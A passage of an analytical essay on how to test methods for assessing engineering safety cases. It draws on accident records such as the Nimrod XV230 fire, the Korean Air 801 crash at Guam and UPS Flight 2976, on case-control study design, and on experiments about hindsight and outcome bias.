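The launches are not independent cases. They came from a much smaller number of rocket designs, and hundreds of launches of one design provide a lot of evidence about that rocket but only one or a few arguments to rate. The rockets also improved quickly. Thor, an early American launcher, failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and its successor, Delta, used more reliable parts. Across the vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the chance of loss typically halved over about 40 flights, because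 engineers removed each cause of failure once they had found it. Pooling could still work in a field with many designs, frequent failures and written arguments that somebody had rated in advance. These would mostly be fields where failure is tolerable, and a method that works there might not work for reactors.

Combining industries provides more arguments to compare, but it can make useless ratings look informative. Suppose two industries have equally many systems. In the first, reviewers rate 90 per cent of arguments as strong, and 1 system in 10,000 has a catastrophe. In the second, they rate 10 per cent as strong, and 1 system in 1,000 has a catastrophe. Within each industry, the risk is the same whether an argument is rated strong or weak. But in the combined data, the risk is 9.1 in 10,000 for systems with arguments rated weak and 1.9 in 10,000 for those with arguments rated strong,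 a nearly fivefold difference that comes only from mixing the industries. Comparing systems only within each industry avoids this error, but then there are again too few accidents to test the ratings.

A deeper problem with borrowing records from other systems is that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two systems are, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. They asked whether building software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight, and had no way to answer. The choice of comparison can also become self-serving. Downer and Ramana (2020) write in *Empires built on sand* that governments have treated Chernobyl and Fukushima as exceptions that reveal little about other reactors. Some differences between reactors do matter, but people who can exclude each accident after it happens can defend any safety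 record.

### Predicted and observed accidents

Accident records are more useful for checking a risk figure for a whole fleet. Nuclear engineers calculate such figures by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. The first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted that an American reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is a rate of about 1 in 5,000, four times the prediction.

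The result depends heavily on how one counts accidents. Raju includes less famous accidents and counts each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, and so finds eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 4 per cent, and of eight or more about 1 in 700,000. Raju thinks it is wrong to count Fukushima as one accident, but his calculation assumes independence, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Sornette and colleagues, who count three to five accidents where about one was expected, find the discrepancy worrying but warn that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions.

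Raju also tests a much bolder prediction, the French company Areva's calculation that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju puts the probability that the true rate is this low at 5 in 10²⁴, and concludes that probabilistic risk assessment is seriously flawed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the accidents happened in older designs. Raju allows for improvement in a second model and still gets a probability of only 3 in 10¹⁶. That result depends largely on the model's assumption that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, because Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the observed average. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), grew out of one commissioner's concern that comparisons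 with worldwide accident statistics were oversimplified. It identifies the diversity of the plants as a source of uncertainty. The accident record still gives good reason to distrust Areva's figure, but it does not reliably show how wrong the figure is.

The Space Shuttle is a favourable case for checking risk estimates against accident records. One early analysis, by Wiggins, put the chance of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, and another, by Weatherwax, put it at 1 in 35. NASA lost two crews in 135 flights. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than 1 per cent. At 1 in 35, the expected number of losses is nearly four, and the chance of two or fewer is about 26 per cent. The outcomes therefore clearly favour Weatherwax's figure over Wiggins's. They do not show that Weatherwax's way of assessing risk would do better on other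 spacecraft, because both analyses concerned a single vehicle.

A correct risk estimate for a fleet also doesn't show which of its members have the better safety arguments. If an analyst gave every reactor in the world the true average risk, the predicted number of accidents would be right, but the analyst would not know which reactors were more dangerous. If every reactor's figure were four times too low, the total would be wrong, but the reactors could still be ranked correctly. To check the ranking, we would need separate accident rates for plants with strong and weak arguments, and there is too little data to distinguish even the rates of different countries. India had run its reactors for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and its prime minister called the record impeccable. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a core-damage accident every 131 reactor-years,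 a rate about 14 times Raju's world average.

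## Can the safety cases of systems that later had accidents serve as a test?

Researchers who cannot wait for thousands of systems to finish their service lives can start from accidents that have already happened. They find the safety argument that people relied on before the accident and ask whether an assessment method would have picked out the part that proved wrong. This kind of retrospective review has four steps:

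1. Choose the accidents by a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can select the ones that suit the method.
2. Recover the argument as it stood on some date before the accident, without later corrections.
3. Have assessors apply the method to it.
4. Compare what they flagged with the claim, evidence or inference that failed.

The last step needs a scoring rule. A loose rule counts any unfavourable verdict on the safety case as a hit, while a strict rule counts only a verdict that names the part that failed.

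### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the first warnings came 11 minutes after the aircraft had refuelled in mid-air, and the last radio contact came five minutes later. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had collected in a compartment, the No. 7 tank dry bay, where it touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review of the loss, described pipes at 400 degrees in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

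The Nimrod's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, listed this fire as hazard H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes two failures over H73. BAE Systems never properly assessed it and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The project team, which then had to settle the outstanding risks, classed it as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that George Baber, who led the team, said they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. The review concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers", but it did list this one, with a likelihood that was badly underestimated.

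There was evidence against "improbable". JPT's *A "Normal" Accident*, an engineer's account for the oil industry, reports that fuel leaks in the fleet rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. But nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks or analysing past duct failures, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a "wake up call". The review also blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects Haddon-Cave's findings with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

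Whether an assessment method would have caught the error depends on which version of the argument the assessors see. In the reports that BAE Systems handed over in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Almost anyone who read the reports would have noticed this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without reading any of them, so its approval is no evidence of how well careful reading works. But a reader who flagged every open hazard would have flagged H73 along with the rest of that 40 per cent, so catching it this way would be weak evidence that the method works.

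In the finished version, H73 had a classification and looked settled. A reviewer could have challenged it only by asking for leak and duct records that nobody had analysed. A numerical method would have done no better if the analyst had entered "improbable" as the likelihood, because the mistake would have carried through the arithmetic to the top claim.

### The altitude warnings at Guam

Korean Air 801 flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam in the early hours of 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, and the captain descended too early. A computer system on the ground should have alerted air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low, but Greenwell and Knight recount in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?* that officials had deliberately switched off its warnings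 for almost the whole area.

The system covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the Guam radar. It had produced many nuisance alarms, so local managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added a zone with a radius of 54 miles in which it gave no warnings. This left only a ring one mile wide, far from the runway, with 3.6 per cent of the original area. Investigators later simulated the flight without the zone and found that the system would have given a warning 64 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, judged that this would have given the controllers time to alert the crew and the crew time to act.

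Greenwell and Knight had to reconstruct the safety argument. They described a set of barriers against flying a working aircraft into the ground:

- Landing equipment such as the glideslope guides the aircraft down.
- The crew follow published minimum altitudes and check one another.
- A device on board calls out the height above the ground.
- The system on the ground alerts controllers, who can warn the crew.

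Any one of these barriers can prevent the accident. If the four were independent and each failed once in 100 approaches (an invented figure), all four would fail together once in 100 million. At Guam, two were already out of action before the aircraft arrived, which would raise the chance of all four failing to 1 in 10,000. The barriers' independence was also doubtful, because nuisance alarms had led managers to silence the ground system. Greenwell and Knight suggest that nuisance messages over Guam may also explain why the crew largely ignored the device on board.

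Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, turned this idea into a general framework. They treat a safety case as having a lifecycle, in which a failure in service becomes evidence about the argument. The analyst uses the failure to look for flaws in the argument and draws lessons and recommendations from them. They developed the framework because ordinary accident analysis often reveals less about such flaws than it could, and they illustrated it with the failure history of an air traffic control safety system.

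The history of the Guam system shows how such tracing can work:

- **The failure:** controllers received no warning about a low aircraft.
- **The claim it contradicts:** the ground system detects low aircraft near the airport.
- **The support for that claim:** engineers had installed a working system in 1990, and the FAA inspected the facility regularly.
- **The flaw:** the installation showed only that the original settings worked. The silent zone came into use in February 1995, and nobody had analysed its effect on safety.
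- **The remedy:** nobody may change the settings without a new safety analysis.

If the analysis had stopped at the silent zone, the remedy would have been only to remove it. The FAA went further, with a national review and new rules for certifying the systems. But after an aircraft crashed at Houston in January 1998, investigators found that the warning system there used a minimum altitude of 100 feet instead of 402. Investigators had found the same kind of error at Dulles airport in 1994. Greenwell and Knight reasonably conclude that the underlying problem was a lack of control over changes to the software and its settings.

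The framework is more convincing as a way to learn from an accident than as a test of assessors. Greenwell and Knight reconstructed the argument after learning which barriers had failed, and their version lists the ground system separately, so any reader can ask whether it was switched on. An engineer writing in 1994 might have said only that the FAA maintained its warning systems to an approved standard. Assessors who found the problem in the reconstruction might have missed it in the engineer's version.

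The FAA's inspections provide better evidence, because they took place before the crash. In July 1995 an inspector recorded the silent zone as an "informational" item and recommended no follow-up. The zone went unmentioned in another inspection in May 1997. The 1995 inspector had found the right fact but misjudged its importance, so even the strict scoring rule needs to specify how serious a warning must be to count as a hit.

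### The bearing on UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed after its left engine separated from the wing shortly after takeoff. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, describes what emerged at the NTSB's later hearings. By then the investigation had traced the separation to a failed bearing in the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing.

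Aircraft makers classify a part as a principal structural element if its failure from fatigue could be catastrophic. Such parts usually get stricter analysis and more frequent inspections. The bearing was in the lower class, for parts whose failure would not be catastrophic. In 2011 Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the MD-11, told operators in a service letter that bearing failures were not a safety-of-flight concern. In 2015 it asked the FAA to extend the inspection interval from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. Operators had already reported at least five fractures, after 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 flights. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

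The argument for the longer interval was that the bearing would rarely break between inspections, and that an aircraft would remain safe if it did. The five fractures are strong evidence against the first claim but much less clear evidence against the second, since none had brought down an aircraft. A reviewer could even have taken them as reassurance, much as people took the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. A good reviewer would have asked whether a broken bearing put extra load on the metal around it, and whether anyone had checked.

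None of these fractures had happened when regulators certified the MD-11 in 1990, so accepting the classification then may have been reasonable, but accepting it in 2015 was much harder to justify. Anyone who used the accident as a test would have to say whether the assessors were judging the 1990 argument or the 2015 one, and wait for the NTSB's final report in case it changed the explanation.

### Adding systems that had no accident

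It is easy to find a flaw in each of these arguments, but accident cases can supply only hits and misses, not false alarms, because every system in the sample failed. A reviewer who rejected every safety case would get a perfect score on them. JPT's article cites a claim by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, that engineering projects that went well are as chaotic as those that went badly, with outdated drawings and poorly communicated changes in both.

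In *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases*, Holloway and Johnson derived three principles for the safety cases of advanced flight controls from five crashes that were among the worst of their kind in two decades. One principle is that pilots must have enough information about the control system to understand what it can do. Studying accidents is a sensible way to find things worth checking, but it cannot show that safety cases which follow the principles belong to safer aircraft, because nobody looked at how often aircraft that never crashed violated them.

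Epidemiologists solve a similar problem with case-control studies. To find out whether smoking causes a rare cancer, they compare patients who have it with similar people who do not, and ask how many in each group smoked. Researchers could use the same design to compare the safety cases of systems that had accidents with those of similar systems that did not. Assessors would judge the safety cases without knowing which systems had accidents.

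Comparing systems that had accidents with systems that did not takes far fewer systems than following systems until they retire, which would take about 21,200 to detect a tenfold difference in risk. If half of all systems have weak arguments and are ten times as likely to have a catastrophe, 10 in every 11 catastrophes will happen to that half. By the same approximation, about 16 systems that had accidents and 16 that did not would be enough to detect the difference, though an exact test would need somewhat more.

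A method with less power to discriminate is a different matter. In this invented example, assessors look for serious flaws in 10 accident cases and 20 comparison cases:

| | Serious flaw found | No serious flaw found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems that had an accident** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Comparison systems** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Without the second row, the method seems to work well, with a hit rate of 80 per cent. But it also has a false-alarm rate of 70 per cent, if we count every flaw found in a comparison case as a false alarm. The usual summary is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a flaw in the two groups:

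(8 / 2) / (14 / 6) = 4 / 2.33 ≈ 1.7.

A ratio of 1 would mean that flaws were equally common in both groups. To get an approximate 95 per cent interval, we divide and multiply the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/8 + 1/2 + 1/14 + 1/6)) ≈ 6.2,

which gives a range from about 0.3 to 11. The data are therefore compatible with an excellent method, a useless one, or one that finds more flaws in the safer systems.

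Adding comparison cases would hardly narrow the interval. Even with thousands of them, and the same 70 per cent false-alarm rate, it would still run from about 0.4 to 8, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten accidents. Reliably distinguishing 80 per cent from 70 per cent would take about 290 safety cases in each group.

Ten accidents could still be enough to recognise a very good method. If the assessors had found serious flaws in only 6 of the 20 comparison cases, the odds ratio would be 9.3, with an interval from about 1.5 to 58. That would be decent evidence that the method can tell the groups apart, but the method's accuracy would remain very uncertain. Ten accidents would usually be too few to rank two reasonably good methods.

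The comparison systems also have to resemble the accident systems in age, industry and the rules that governed their safety cases. For the Nimrod, good candidates would be other old military aircraft whose safety cases the Ministry of Defence required under the same 2002 regulations. Haddon-Cave gives reason to expect many flaws in those safety cases. He lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and audits that examined the process instead of the substance. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. The Nimrod's safety case would have failed a checklist based on these shortcomings, but the safety cases of many aircraft that never caught fire would probably have failed it too. Reviewers have also found flaws in three published safety cases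 that were not chosen because of an accident.

### Getting the documents

After a major accident, an inquiry may get access to a confidential safety case and publish much of what it finds, as Haddon-Cave did. No inquiry does this for the comparison systems. Researchers might then have thousands of pages about each accident system but only a short public summary of each of the others, and they would find more flaws where they had more to read. An equal-information rule, like the one Grove's team used, would help. Assessors should see only documents written before the accident, and the same kinds of documents for both groups.

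Even this would not make the groups look alike. An aviation engineer who reads about a hot duct in the No. 7 tank dry bay will probably recognise the Nimrod, and knowing the outcome can change a reviewer's verdict. Researchers can remove names and serial numbers, but removing the technical details would also remove the argument. Less famous accidents would be easier to disguise, but they are less likely to have been investigated thoroughly, and without a thorough investigation it may be unclear which part of the argument failed.

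When no written argument survives, somebody has to reconstruct it, as at Guam. The arguments for the comparison systems would then have to be reconstructed too, preferably by people who did not know which systems had failed. Leaving out systems with no surviving written argument would create another bias, since organisations that write and keep careful records may differ in safety from those that do not.

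### Which accidents, and which flaws?

Accidents in case studies are an unrepresentative sample of the ways safety arguments can be wrong. In three of the five crashes Holloway and Johnson examined, the NTSB mainly blamed inspection or maintenance: an undetected crack in an engine disk, poor lubrication of a tail mechanism, and wrongly adjusted elevator controls. An assessment method good at finding design errors might do badly on this sample and much better on another.

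A fourth crash, American Airlines 587 in 2001, shows that people can disagree even about which argument failed. The aircraft's tail fin broke off after the first officer made large, repeated rudder movements. The NTSB found that the fin had performed as designed and certified, and that the loads on it were about twice the certified limit. The mistaken assumption was about how pilots would use the rudder, and many pilots misunderstood how much protection the structure gave them. Researchers who scored the accident as a failure of the argument for the fin's strength would penalise a reviewer who had correctly accepted that argument.

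Flaws that played no part in an accident also complicate the scoring. The Nimrod review found BAE Systems' work "riddled with errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation", many of which presumably had nothing to do with the fire. Under the loose scoring rule, a reviewer who rejected the safety case because of a mistake about the landing gear would score a hit. The strict rule avoids this, but it can't be applied to the comparison group, where no part of the system has failed and so there is no particular flaw for the reviewer to find.

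Researchers could instead compare different parts of the same safety case. For the Nimrod, they would check whether a method flagged H73 more readily than the other hazards. If it flagged 40 per cent of all the hazards, it would have had a 40 per cent chance of including H73 by luck. But if it flagged 40 per cent of the hazards in each of ten accident cases, and flagged the fatal hazard in eight of them, the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be about 1 per cent. This approach also wouldn't require other companies' documents.

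However, this test would only measure how well a method finds the weakest part of an argument. A method could do that well without being able to judge whether the system as a whole was acceptably safe. Some of the other flagged hazards might also have been as dangerous as H73 but not have caused an accident before XV230 was lost. Counting them as false alarms would make a good method look worse than it is.

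## How much does knowing about an accident change a reviewer's verdict?

A reviewer who recognises the Nimrod in an anonymised safety case already knows where to look for the flaw, and may also judge the work more harshly because 14 people died. Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how foreseeable it was, from outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turned out badly.

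Suppose an infusion pump's new sensor misses an air bubble and a patient dies. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks anyone could have predicted the death. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the risk looked tiny beforehand, but still marks the maker down for taking it. In a study based on past accidents, either bias would make an assessment method look better than it is, because reviewers would find more fault with the systems that failed.

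### Judging a war after hearing who won

In the founding experiment on hindsight bias, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group got a different ending, so most of them believed something false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the account. These are the averages for one set of students, with 20 in each group:

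| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

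Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students considered important. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a table of fuel leaks deep inside a safety case will probably stand out to a reviewer who knows that the aircraft caught fire.

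Someone who hears that the British won may learn something about British armies, so the higher estimates were not necessarily mistakes. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not been told the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. An inquiry has much the same task when it judges what a competent reviewer should have seen before an accident.

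In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people that an ending had happened raised the odds they gave it, and by a larger factor when the ending had seemed less likely in advance. Major accidents are much less likely than any of these endings, so the effect on safety reviewers could be larger, but the experiments did not test events that unlikely.

### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether an outcome affects how people judge a decision even when it doesn't change their estimate of the risk. They did this by stating the probabilities. In one of their cases, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision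 on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The average difference over seven such pairs of cases was 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group these seven still rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight mistakenly believed that they had ignored the outcomes.

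In another experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Readers imagined a student choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with each of them winning $20 if the student drew a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix. In one version the student tried the mystery deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another the student won with the mystery deck, switched anyway and won again. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, so the student who lost had made the better decision. But 12 of 29 readers became less willing to let that student choose for them in future, compared with one of 29 for the student who won.

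In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with a larger sample of 692 participants and found the bias again.

### Is the effect large?

The average hindsight effect is fairly modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a standardised difference of 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who do not. The two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a standardised difference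 of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and safety review is more like a case history.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a standardised difference of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant effect, although its pooled estimate was slightly positive at 0.12. The other failure also looked for a link with depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words as *Hindsight Bias*, so it may come from the same participants. Because so many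 other studies have found an effect, these failures are better evidence that its size varies than that it does not exist.

### Anaesthetists and a drawbridge

The experiment closest to safety review comes from medicine, because its participants were experts judging work in their own field. Since 1985, American anaesthetists have studied closed malpractice claims to find out what causes injuries. The project relies on independent reviewers to judge whether substandard care contributed. Its investigators examined whether relying on these judgments biased the findings, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

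In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered either a temporary or a permanent injury. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in having a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They divided the versions at random into two sets for 112 practising anaesthetists to review. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by about as much when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

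The experimenters had invented half of the injuries, so severity was a poor guide to anything missing from the case summaries. With real records, a reviewer could reasonably take a worse injury as a sign of worse care that the summary left out.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked whether a hazard was likely enough to justify a precaution, a question safety cases often have to answer. In their scenario, ice or debris caught under a city's drawbridge in winter could cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator is worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10 per cent a year.

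Seventy-six Stanford students listened to about 30 minutes of evidence. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, but a retired colleague claimed to remember four or five cases in 40 years. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. Two other groups heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision.

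At the planning meeting, six of 25 students (24 per cent) wanted the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) found the city liable for not having hired one. The samples are small, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is 11 to 54 percentage points. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame, however likely they think the flood was. But Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

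The difference does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the students at the trial could have judged the danger more accurately.

No published experiment appears to have given safety engineers the same safety case with and without news of an accident. The closest is *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, where only luck prevented failure. They rated the manager about as favourably after a near miss as after a success. Researchers have also given professional accident investigators a mock industrial accident, but they varied what the investigators already knew about the worker and the equipment, not the outcome.

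Even without a direct experiment, it is possible to estimate how much damage the bias could do. Suppose that reviewers using a worthless method find a serious flaw in 24 per cent of safety cases, whether or not the system later had an accident. If knowing about an accident raises this to 57 per cent, as in the drawbridge experiment, the odds ratio will be

(0.57 / 0.43) / (0.24 / 0.76) ≈ 4.2,

when it should be 1. An effect of average size would also be a problem. A common approximation converts a standardised difference *d* into an odds ratio of exp(π*d*/√3), which is about 2 for *d* = 0.39. That is more than the ratio of 1.7 in the invented comparison of ten accident cases with 20 others, so hindsight alone could have produced that result.

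### What an accident properly teaches

It would be a mistake to ignore accidents altogether when judging safety arguments. Suppose that 10 per cent of accepted safety cases are seriously flawed, and that over their service lives 1 per cent of the systems with flawed cases have an accident, compared with 0.1 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 accepted systems:

| | Systems | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
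| **Seriously flawed safety case** | 1,000 | 10 |
| **No serious flaw** | 9,000 | 9 |

Of the 19 systems that have an accident, ten have flawed safety cases. News of an accident should therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to 10/19, or about 53 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(flaw | accident) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.53.

Making this adjustment does not make a reviewer biased, but becoming certain that there was a flaw goes too far, because nearly half of these accidents happen to systems with sound arguments.

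The calculation also does not account for whether anybody could have found the flaw beforehand. Suppose careful reading would have exposed only half of the flaws, and the rest depended on facts missing from the documents, such as an undisclosed change of sensor. If both kinds are equally dangerous, only five of the 19 accidents, about 26 per cent, involve a flaw that a reviewer should have caught. An accident does make it more likely that the documents contained a visible flaw, but the reviewer still probably missed nothing.

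According to Baron and Hershey, an outcome can be evidence about a decision when the decision-makers had information that the person judging them lacks. For example, it is sensible to suspect bad decisions after a space shuttle accident when nothing else is known. If the person judging already has all their information, the outcome adds nothing about how well the decision-makers used it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for handling outcomes in a "scattershot fashion" instead of asking when an outcome is useful evidence about the earlier decision.

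Knowing the outcome can undermine the validation of an assessment method even if reviewers use that knowledge perfectly rationally. A reviewer who knew which systems had accidents could get a perfect score without opening the safety cases. Using the figures above, this reviewer would give each accident case a 53 per cent chance of a serious flaw and each of the others slightly less than 10 per cent. Rejecting every case with a chance above 50 per cent would then reject every accident system and accept every comparison system. The verdicts would be based on the accident record, which is also what personnel psychologists would call the criterion, the standard used to check them. Reviewers in such a study therefore need to be ignorant of the outcome even if they are unbiased.

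### Ways to protect the verdict

Telling reviewers to be careful does not reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski summarise earlier experiments in which researchers warned people about it, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, all without success. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help.

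Asking reviewers to consider other outcomes has a better theoretical basis, since people who know how a story ended may find other endings hard to imagine. In the drawbridge experiment, the judge warned students in one of the two trial groups that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not hear the instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the studies where the technique did reduce the bias, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes could have happened, or list facts that supported them. A safety reviewer could write down how the aircraft might have flown safely until retirement. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in those that did not.

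Giving reviewers only documents dated before the accident stops them from using facts that came to light later. Dekker observes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators usually know far more about an accident than the people involved did. But this precaution cannot be enough by itself, because knowing the outcome can bias reviewers even when they have no other new information. Fischhoff's groups read the same account of the war, and the anaesthetists read the same account of the care, so the bias came from a single added or altered fact about the outcome. The choice of documents can also be biased. A researcher who knows that a fuel leak caused the fire may well include the leak records and leave out 50 other reports that looked equally important at the time. It would be safer to include everything that a reviewer at the time could have requested, or to have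 someone who does not know about the accident choose the documents.

A checklist fixed in advance prevents reviewers from inventing a new requirement to fit the accident. It works best if the questions have factual answers. "Does the safety case give the rate of fuel leaks?" leaves less room for hindsight than "Is the fire risk adequately assessed?", which calls for the kind of judgement that shifted in the experiments. But a checklist written after the Nimrod review may include questions drawn from that accident, so a good score on it would partly reflect prior knowledge of what went wrong.

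Hiding the outcome deals with both biases and with rational guessing. Legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials so that the jury judges the defendant's conduct before it learns what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they see enormous practical difficulties, since jurors can guess from the trial itself that there was an accident. Reviewers would make the same guess if every safety case in a study came from a disaster.

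The matched comparison cases in a case-control study help to prevent this, as long as the researcher does not tell reviewers how many there are. Without matching, reviewers could identify the accident cases by their age, length or style. No experiment seems to have measured how well this works for safety cases, but the logic is the same as in a blinded drug trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the real medicine.

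Researchers can also check whether the blinding worked. Suppose ten of 30 safety cases come from systems that had accidents, and reviewers pick the ten they think these are. By chance they would get three or four right on average, and six or more only about 4 per cent of the time. A high score could mean that the blinding failed, but it could also mean that skilled reviewers identified the accident systems from their weak arguments, which is the ability the study is meant to detect. The researcher should therefore also ask reviewers whether they recognised the systems, and how.

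### Accidents that everybody has read about

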